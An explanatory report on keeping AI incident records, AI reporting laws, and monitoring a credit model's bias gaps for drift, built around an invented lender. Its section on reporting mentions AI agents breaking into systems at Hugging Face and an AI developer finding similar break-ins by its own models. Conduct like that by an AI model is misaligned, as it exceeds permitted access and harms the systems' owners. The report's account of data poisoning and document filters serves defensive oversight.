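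The collections contain much less about systems like the lender's scoring model. The Agent Incident Registry excludes models that only decide eligibility. Mengesha and colleagues say databases are least likely to capture cases such as a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes, because the harm is spread out and no single victim has the means to pursue it. The lender will have to look for such problems in its own records.

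### Why failures go unrecorded

Companies often have a legal reason not to write failures down. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains that a company's honest account of how its AI caused harm may become evidence in a lawsuit against it. He recommends that in-house lawyers help turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. That could work, but engineers can't reproduce a failure from a requirement such as "improve document screening", so the lawyers need to leave in the details needed to repeat it. Staff can also help by recording facts ("the filter doesn't read comments") and leaving out guesses about who was negligent.

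McGregor also wants a blameless culture like aviation's, where people report failures because they expect the organisation to fix the cause rather than punish them. The lender could promise not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake they report. The promise shouldn't cover an officer who took a bribe, and the fraud manager should investigate such cases separately.

Another obstacle is that a useful record may contain payslips or passwords. The lender can keep these in a restricted store with a deletion date and put only a reference and a hash in the record. The regression test uses an invented applicant, so engineers don't need the original payslip after reproducing the failure. The lender should also replace any password that appears in a log.

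A detailed report can also help attackers. Kumar and colleagues publish short excerpts as evidence and no new attack code. The lender could give the filter's maker the full payslip file immediately, and tell other lenders only that some filters ignore PDF comments. Once the maker has released a fix, the lender could share the test with them too.

Finally, people won't fill in a long form. If staff report 20 failures a month, a half-hour form takes ten hours a month, and they will probably stop reporting near misses first. The clerk fills in only three entries in the lender's record, which might take two minutes. Software has to collect the technical details when the failure happens, because they are hard to recover later. For 390 of the 487 records in the Agent Incident Registry, the sources don't show whether the safeguards worked.

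### Who has to be told

The main AI laws require reports only about the most serious events or only from a few large developers. The table shows the rules as of late 2026.

| Law | Who must report | What | Deadline | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | December 2027 for credit scoring |
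| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | Yes |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products | Vulnerabilities that attackers are using; severe security incidents | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | Since 11 September 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes |
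| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models | The same incidents as in California | Not yet applicable | January 2027 |

The EU's high-risk duty is the one most likely to affect a lender. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, and that the rules for them apply from 2 December 2027. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, but not the reporting article, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. On the natural reading, a lender has nothing to report under that article until the classification rules apply.

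If the invented lender makes loans in the EU, it will be the provider of its scoring model, because it built the model. A company that only uses someone else's high-risk system has to tell the provider about a serious incident, according to *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI. Sam restart systemu nie wystarczy*, a guide to the duty in the Polish newspaper Gazeta Prawna. A provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later, so it doesn't have to find the cause before the deadline.

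The doctored payslip wouldn't count even after December 2027, because the EU definition requires actual harm, which excludes near misses. The lender isn't a frontier developer, so the American laws don't cover it. The Cyber Resilience Act might apply to the filter's maker. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that a manufacturer's 24 hours start when it is reasonably certain that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, so the lender's call could start that period. Leaks of personal data fall under data protection law, which has separate deadlines.

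Even the largest AI companies may not have to report every serious event. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act covered that incident but may not cover future ones.

The European Commission (2025) wrote in draft guidance that reporting should give authorities early warning and build public trust. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports go to different authorities, none of which has to combine or publish them. Companies that want to learn from each other's failures will still depend mostly on voluntary disclosure.

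### Do records prevent repeats?

McGregor credits aviation's safety largely to its analysis of past accidents, and most advocates of AI incident databases make the same comparison. The comparison is reasonable, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over the same decades, so it can't show how much the accident records contributed. The argument also depends on companies sharing what they know, and McGregor says that after eight years, the sharing he hoped for between companies and governments hasn't happened.

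The evidence from AI consists mostly of single cases. The clearest success is the review in which Anthropic found break-ins by its own models after OpenAI disclosed the one at Hugging Face. That shows one company's report can help another find its failures, though not that it prevents new ones. OpenAI didn't act on its own warnings from May in time to prevent the Hugging Face break-in.

Knowing the cause of a failure isn't always enough to fix it, either. Anthropic tried to correct auto mode's mistakes about consent by changing the check's instructions, but when it described the work, it hadn't found a change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

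Nobody appears to have compared organisations that keep such records with similar ones that don't. At the end of each year, though, the lender's head of risk could at least count how many new failures had a cause that already appeared in a closed record. If 6 of 30 did, the lender should find out whether someone closed those records without fixing the cause, or whether engineers fixed it and a later version brought it back. In the second case, the regression test either didn't run or was too narrow.

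## Recording drift in bias and acting on it

The invented lender's failure records contain only events that somebody noticed. If its scoring model slowly starts refusing more people from one group, nobody may notice, because each refusal looks ordinary. The lender can find the problem only by comparing groups over time. A bias gap is the difference between two groups in a stated measure, and fairness drift is a change in that gap after a system goes into use.

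### Three bias gaps

The lender could compare two groups of applicants, such as men and women, on three measures:

approval rate = applicants approved ÷ all applicants

true-positive rate = approved applicants who would repay ÷ all applicants who would repay

calibration error = average predicted chance of repaying − share who repay

Each gap is one group's figure minus the other's. The approval gap shows the difference in how often the two groups get loans, and the true-positive gap shows whether reliable borrowers in both groups have the same chance of getting one. The calibration gap shows whether the model overestimates one group's likelihood of repaying relative to the other's.

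Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, show how the approval rate depends on the share of a group who would repay, r:

approval rate = r × true-positive rate + (1 − r) × false-positive rate

The false-positive rate is the share of people approved among those who wouldn't repay. Suppose the lender's model has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20% in both groups, and predicts an 89% chance of repayment for everyone it approves. Then a large employer closes, and more people in group B become unable to repay.

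| | Group A | Group B | Group B after the closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 70% | 65% | 57% |
| True-positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Approval rate | 62% | 59% | 54% |
| Approved borrowers who repay | 90.3% | 88.1% | 84.1% |
| Calibration error | −1.3 points | +0.9 points | +4.9 points |

The closure widens the approval gap from 3 points to about 8 and the calibration gap from 2.2 points to 6.2, although nobody has changed the model. The true-positive gap stays at zero, so someone monitoring only that gap would conclude that nothing had changed.

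Asiaee and Aryan prove that the true-positive gap stays the same if the model's input data looks the same as before, both for people who would repay and for people who wouldn't. A closure could easily break that assumption, because some reliable borrowers would now have a recent period of unemployment.

The lender usually can't bring all three gaps to zero. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, cites a proof that calibration and equal error rates generally can't both hold when groups have different repayment rates. Equal approval rates and equal error rates also conflict, unless the model's decisions carry no information about who will repay. The lender therefore has to decide which gap matters most, and should write down its reasons before it sees any results.

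### Why gaps change

The closure changed outcomes, but a bias gap can also change because different people start applying. If the lender joins a price comparison website, its model will score people unlike those in its training data. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, describe a hospital model that predicts suicidal behaviour. Staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one true case. When the hospital applied the model to a much broader population, the number rose to 136, but only to 22 among the original kind of patient. They didn't compare demographic groups in this example, but a bias gap would probably have opened if most of the new patients had come from one group.

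A model's past decisions can also distort the data for its next version. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) points out that when a firm wrongly rejects a qualified person, it never learns of the mistake. If the lender refuses reliable borrowers from group B, its records will contain few examples of such people repaying, and a retrained model may refuse them again.

Tampering with training labels can also change a bias gap. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) cites research showing that malicious noise in training data can significantly undermine fairness constraints, the limits on bias that developers build into training.

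Finally, someone may update the model, perhaps to correct the effects of one of the other changes.

### Ten years of surgical predictions

In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) studied 1,739,666 operations at US veterans' hospitals. They trained three models on data from 2013 to predict whether a patient would die, be readmitted or get pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then checked the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black with White patients and women with men.

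The researchers left one version of each model unchanged. A program measured how well the other version's predictions matched outcomes among all patients and adjusted that version when the match got worse. It adjusted the death model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

| Gap | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by sex, readmission | Widened | Returned close to its original size |
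| Accuracy by sex, death | Widened | Widened less |
| Accuracy by sex, pneumonia | Widened | Widened about as much |
| Accuracy by race, pneumonia | Widened | Still widened, though accuracy improved for both groups |
| Calibration by sex, pneumonia | Narrowed | Stayed stable, and was larger than without updates in later years |

The last row shows that a gap between groups can narrow because a model gets worse for one of them. Without updates, the pneumonia model's calibration got worse for men and stayed about the same for women, which narrowed the gap. The updates improved calibration more for men than for women, which left a larger gap. Men probably benefited more because they had about ten times as many operations, so an update aimed at all patients mostly fits men.

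In the same pneumonia model, the accuracy and calibration gaps between the sexes also moved in opposite directions, so a hospital that monitored only one would have reached the wrong conclusion about the other.

A racial gap in accuracy grew even though none of the models used race as an input. The lender's application form doesn't ask about ethnicity, but the lender can't assume from this that its model is free of bias.

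Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory. They tested many trends without fully correcting for the number of tests, so some individual results may be due to chance. They also measured only how well the models predicted, not whether patients received worse care. But the study is good evidence that a single check before release isn't enough, and that the lender should compare groups again after every update.

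### A gap that moved while valuations stood still

A gap can change even when a system's outputs are fixed. In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) studied property tax in Cook County, Illinois, where an assessor values each home every three years and the owner pays tax in proportion to that value. Assessors had long overvalued cheaper homes relative to their sale prices, so the owners of those homes paid too much tax.

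Liu measured this with a price slope, which shows how the ratio of assessed value to sale price changes as the price rises. A slope of zero means cheap and expensive homes have the same ratio, and a negative slope means cheap homes are overvalued relative to expensive ones. In the southern suburbs, the slope was −0.46 in 2017, so a home that sold for twice as much as another had a ratio about 27% lower. While the 2017 valuations were still in force, prices rose fastest in the cheapest neighbourhoods, which moved the slope to −0.38 and reduced that difference to about 23%.

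The market also affected how well a new model seemed to work. The machine-learning model that the county introduced in Chicago in 2021 removed about half of the bias against cheaper homes there, but it had no detectable effect in the southern suburbs in 2023. Rising prices had already corrected part of the bias, then stalled in the neighbourhoods where they had risen fastest, so the new valuations there were too high. Someone who studied only Chicago would have overestimated the model's benefit, while looking only at the southern suburbs might have led them to blame the model for the effects of changing prices.

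Liu concludes that auditors should schedule audits in response to market changes rather than at fixed intervals. Current laws don't require this. New York City requires an annual bias audit of hiring algorithms, and the EU requires a new assessment of a high-risk system when someone substantially modifies it. The EU also requires providers to keep collecting performance data, but doesn't specify what should trigger a review. The lender could run an extra check whenever unemployment rises much faster in one area than in others.

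Property valuation is easier to monitor than lending, because sales keep showing what homes are worth. A lender has to wait to find out who repays, and never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### Adding up small changes

Continuous monitors recalculate a bias gap as decisions arrive. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) built one in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* and tested it on simulated bank loans. After each decision, it gives a range that probably contains the true gap, and the range narrows as more decisions come in. Each update took less than a millisecond.

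That monitor relies on the underlying process staying the same. Averaging over a system's whole history can hide a recent change. If the lender's approval gap is 3 points for 20 quarters and jumps to 8 in the next, the average rises only to about 3.2.

A cumulative-sum alarm reacts faster because it adds up recent increases and forgets quiet periods:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + this quarter's gap − starting gap − slack)

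The slack is a small allowance for chance variation. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply every quarter and the lender approves about 60% of them. The standard error of the gap, which is the typical size of its chance variation, is about 2.2 points:

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 1,000 + 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.022

The lender starts with a gap of 3, sets the slack at 1, and investigates when the sum passes 8.

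| Quarter | Gap (points) | Gap − 3 − 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 8 | 4 | 9 |

The alarm goes off in the fifth quarter. A simpler rule, to investigate any gap more than two standard errors above 3 (about 7.4), would also have caught that quarter's gap of 8. But if the gap rose to 6 and stayed there, the simpler rule would never trigger, while the sum would grow by 2 each quarter and pass 8 in the fifth.

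If these gaps are accurate and group A's approval rate hasn't changed, by the time the alarm goes off the lender has refused about 130 more people in group B than it would have with a steady gap of 3.

The lender should keep a second sum for changes in the other direction. As the surgery study showed, a gap can narrow because the system has got worse for one group.

### False alarms and small groups

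Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, warn that a monitor with a fixed chance of error at each check will almost certainly make a mistake eventually. If each quarterly check has an independent 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one mistake in five years is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). A monitor can instead limit the chance of ever being wrong, but it has to give wider ranges.

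The lender's alarm is less sensitive to chance than that. By a standard approximation, it would give a false alarm about once every 180 quarters, or 45 years, if the true gap stayed at 3. With 20 such sums for different groups and measures, the lender would get a false alarm roughly every two years, which is manageable.

The starting gap matters much more. If the lender measures it in only one quarter and gets 3 points, the true gap could easily be 5. The same alarm would then go off about every two years even though nothing had changed. Averaging the gap over eight quarters reduces its standard error from 2.2 points to about 0.8.

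Small groups also make gaps hard to detect. With 100 applicants per group, the standard error is about 7 points, so one quarter's figures can't reliably distinguish a 10-point gap from no gap. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) recommends calculating the smallest gap detectable with a given group size. If that is larger than the gap that worries the lender, the lender should combine several quarters or admit that it can't tell whether the gap exists.

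Narla gives an extreme example from criminal justice data, where the test set included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. One model's gap in error rates was 100 percentage points with these groups included and 29.6 without them. Leaving out small groups makes the figure more reliable, but the people in them still need some protection, so someone at the lender could read their files individually.

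### What a monitor did in eight tests

Narla also tested a cumulative-sum alarm on models from eight evaluations in areas including lending, health care and education. He first corrected the models by setting different decision thresholds for different groups, then simulated a gradual return towards the original gap. The alarm added up the part of each gap above 11 points (a 10-point limit plus 1 point of slack) and went off when the total passed 10.

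The alarm went off within two checks in 9 of the 21 cases, because the correction had never brought their gaps below the limit. In another 5, the gap started below the limit and the alarm went off seven or eight checks into the simulated drift. It never went off in the other 7. In one of those, the gap reached about 13 points, but the test ended before enough excess had built up to trigger the alarm.

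Because Narla chose the size of the drift, these results show how the alarm behaves but not how often real systems drift. The reference point also matters, because the lender's gaps of 3 to 8 are all below Narla's limit and would never have added anything to his sum. The lender needs a fixed limit to detect a gap that is too large and a starting gap to detect one that has changed. An alarm based only on change would never go off for a model with a steady gap of 20 points.

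### Refused applicants and missing group data

The lender can calculate its approval gap as soon as it makes its decisions. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that gaps based on outcomes are harder to measure when outcomes exist only for accepted people. The lender doesn't know which refused applicants would have repaid, so it can't calculate the true-positive rate directly. It can check calibration only among approved borrowers, and only after they have had time to repay.

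Suppose the lender approves 590 of 1,000 applicants in group B and 520 of them repay. The true-positive rate is 84% if 100 of the refused applicants would also have repaid, and 72% if 200 would have. The lender can't tell from its records which rate is correct.

Lenders often estimate whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, a practice called reject inference, as *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) explains. But these estimates usually rely on borrowers the lender approved, who may differ from those it refused in ways the records don't show. The lender could instead approve a small random sample of applicants it would narrowly have refused and see how many repay. It would lose money on some of these loans, and should exclude anyone who clearly can't afford one.

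Even measuring the approval gap requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to. Some applicants won't say, and some countries restrict asking. The lender could make the question optional and explain that the answer won't affect the decision. It should also track the approval rate of people who don't answer, because the gap may appear to shrink if rejected applicants in one group are less likely to answer.

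The lender can also estimate someone's group from their name or address, but mistakes make the gap look smaller. If the groups are equally large and the lender misclassifies 20% of each, a true gap of 8 points will appear as 4.8. Liu used the racial composition of neighbourhoods instead of each owner's race, because bias in valuations is likely to follow location in a segregated housing market. This can reveal bias between neighbourhoods, but it may miss bias between owners of different races in the same neighbourhood.

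Leaked records of people's ethnicity or health could do serious harm. The lender should keep these records separate from the loan files, so that neither the officers nor the scoring model has access to them, and use a program that reports only totals from them. The lender should also withhold totals for very small groups, since "0 of 2 approved" may reveal a particular person's outcome.

### What to do after an alarm

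The lender should first check that the data is correct, since a changed form or a faulty import can create a false gap. It should then look for tampering by comparing training labels with the payment ledger and checking who changed the data or the model. An attacker may have caused the drift, and retraining on poisoned data could make it permanent.

If the data is sound, the lender needs to find out which applicants the change affects. It can compare approval rates by loan size, area and application route. Suppose it approves 70% of small loans and 40% of large ones in both groups. If the share of group B asking for small loans falls from 60% to 43%, and group A's stays at 70%, the overall approval gap widens from 3 points to about 8. The lender still approves both groups at the same rate for each loan size, but it should find out why group B now needs larger loans and whether its rules for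 large loans are justified.

The lender can then choose among four responses.

| Response | When it makes sense | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate: adjust the predicted chances to match repayment | The model still ranks applicants well, but its predictions are too high or too low | Whether the approval gap gets worse |
| Retrain on newer data | The facts that predict repayment have changed | Every gap, before release |
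| Pause the model | The harm is serious, or nobody can find the cause | Whether officers' own decisions have a larger gap |
| Accept the gap for now | The lender can explain and justify it | Whether the reason still holds on a set date |

Fixing one gap can widen another. After the employer's closure, the model's predictions for group B are too optimistic. Lowering them would make them more accurate but lead to more refusals, which would widen the approval gap. The lender has to choose between more accurate predictions and a narrower approval gap, even if it calls recalibration a technical matter.

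A correction can also make groups more equal by treating everyone worse. In one of Narla's lending tests, a model predicted default for the poorest quarter of borrowers almost three times as often as for the richest. The correction removed nearly all of that difference, but it also raised the share of borrowers predicted to default from under 4% overall to about 40% in every income group. Only 20% of borrowers in the data had defaulted. The lender should look at each group's approval rate as well as the difference between groups.

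Corrections can also do harm when the gap is already small. Narla's corrections narrowed 9 of the 14 gaps that started above 20 points, but widened 3 of the 4 that started below 5 points.

There is no standard rule for when to pause a model. In 2022, Davis and colleagues listed this among the questions researchers and policymakers still had to answer. The lender should decide in advance who can pause the model and how large the gap must be before they do, because pausing will be inconvenient when it is needed.

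Suppose the lender traces its fifth-quarter alarm to payslips. More employers have started using a payroll program that shows weekly pay, and the language model records it as monthly pay. People in group B are more likely to be paid weekly, so the lender has been refusing more of them. The error is in the incomes the scoring model receives, so retraining that model would be the wrong response. The lender should correct how its software reads pay periods, reconsider the applications it wrongly refused and tell those applicants.

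The lender can record all this as it records other failures, adding the gaps, the number of people in each group and the reason for its decision. If it accepts a larger gap, it should keep the original gap on record. Otherwise it could accept three increases of 5 points, each of which looked modest, and end up with a gap of 18 points.

### When a supplier changes the model

The supplier can change the lender's rented language model without asking. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested how long a bias audit of such models remains accurate. In the test, language models decided whether to invest in start-ups, and how much, based on pitches whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Facchini ran the test in September 2025 and twice more in autumn 2026.

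Of the four models in the first test, two had been retired by the following year and one was no longer available through the same service. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk significantly, to about four-fifths of its original size. The retired models' successors also favoured these founders, but to different degrees, and one did so mainly when deciding whether to invest at all.

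Suppliers gave between zero and six months' notice of changes, and less than they had promised in both cases that Facchini could check. An annual audit could therefore describe a model that customers can no longer use.

A newer model isn't necessarily less biased either. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) compared five generations of OpenAI's models and found that several kinds of bias fell up to GPT-4o, then often rose again in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) found that explicit bias fell across earlier generations, while implicit bias persisted or grew.

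Facchini recommends recording the model version with every answer and repeating the audit whenever the model changes. The lender should do both. It should also test the language model every month, because one model's behaviour changed while its version name stayed the same.

The lender's language model could misread some groups' payslips more often than others', even though it doesn't decide who gets a loan. To test this, the lender could make two copies of each of 500 payslips, identical except for the employee's name. Suppose the model gets 20 incomes wrong only on the second copy and 5 wrong only on the first. If the names made no difference, a split that uneven would occur only about once in 250 tests.

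The lender probably can't retrain or recalibrate a rented model, so it would have to work around the problem. It could use an ordinary program to check that the names on payslips match the application, then remove the names before the model reads the payslips. If errors persisted, a clerk could read the affected payslips while the lender looked for another supplier.
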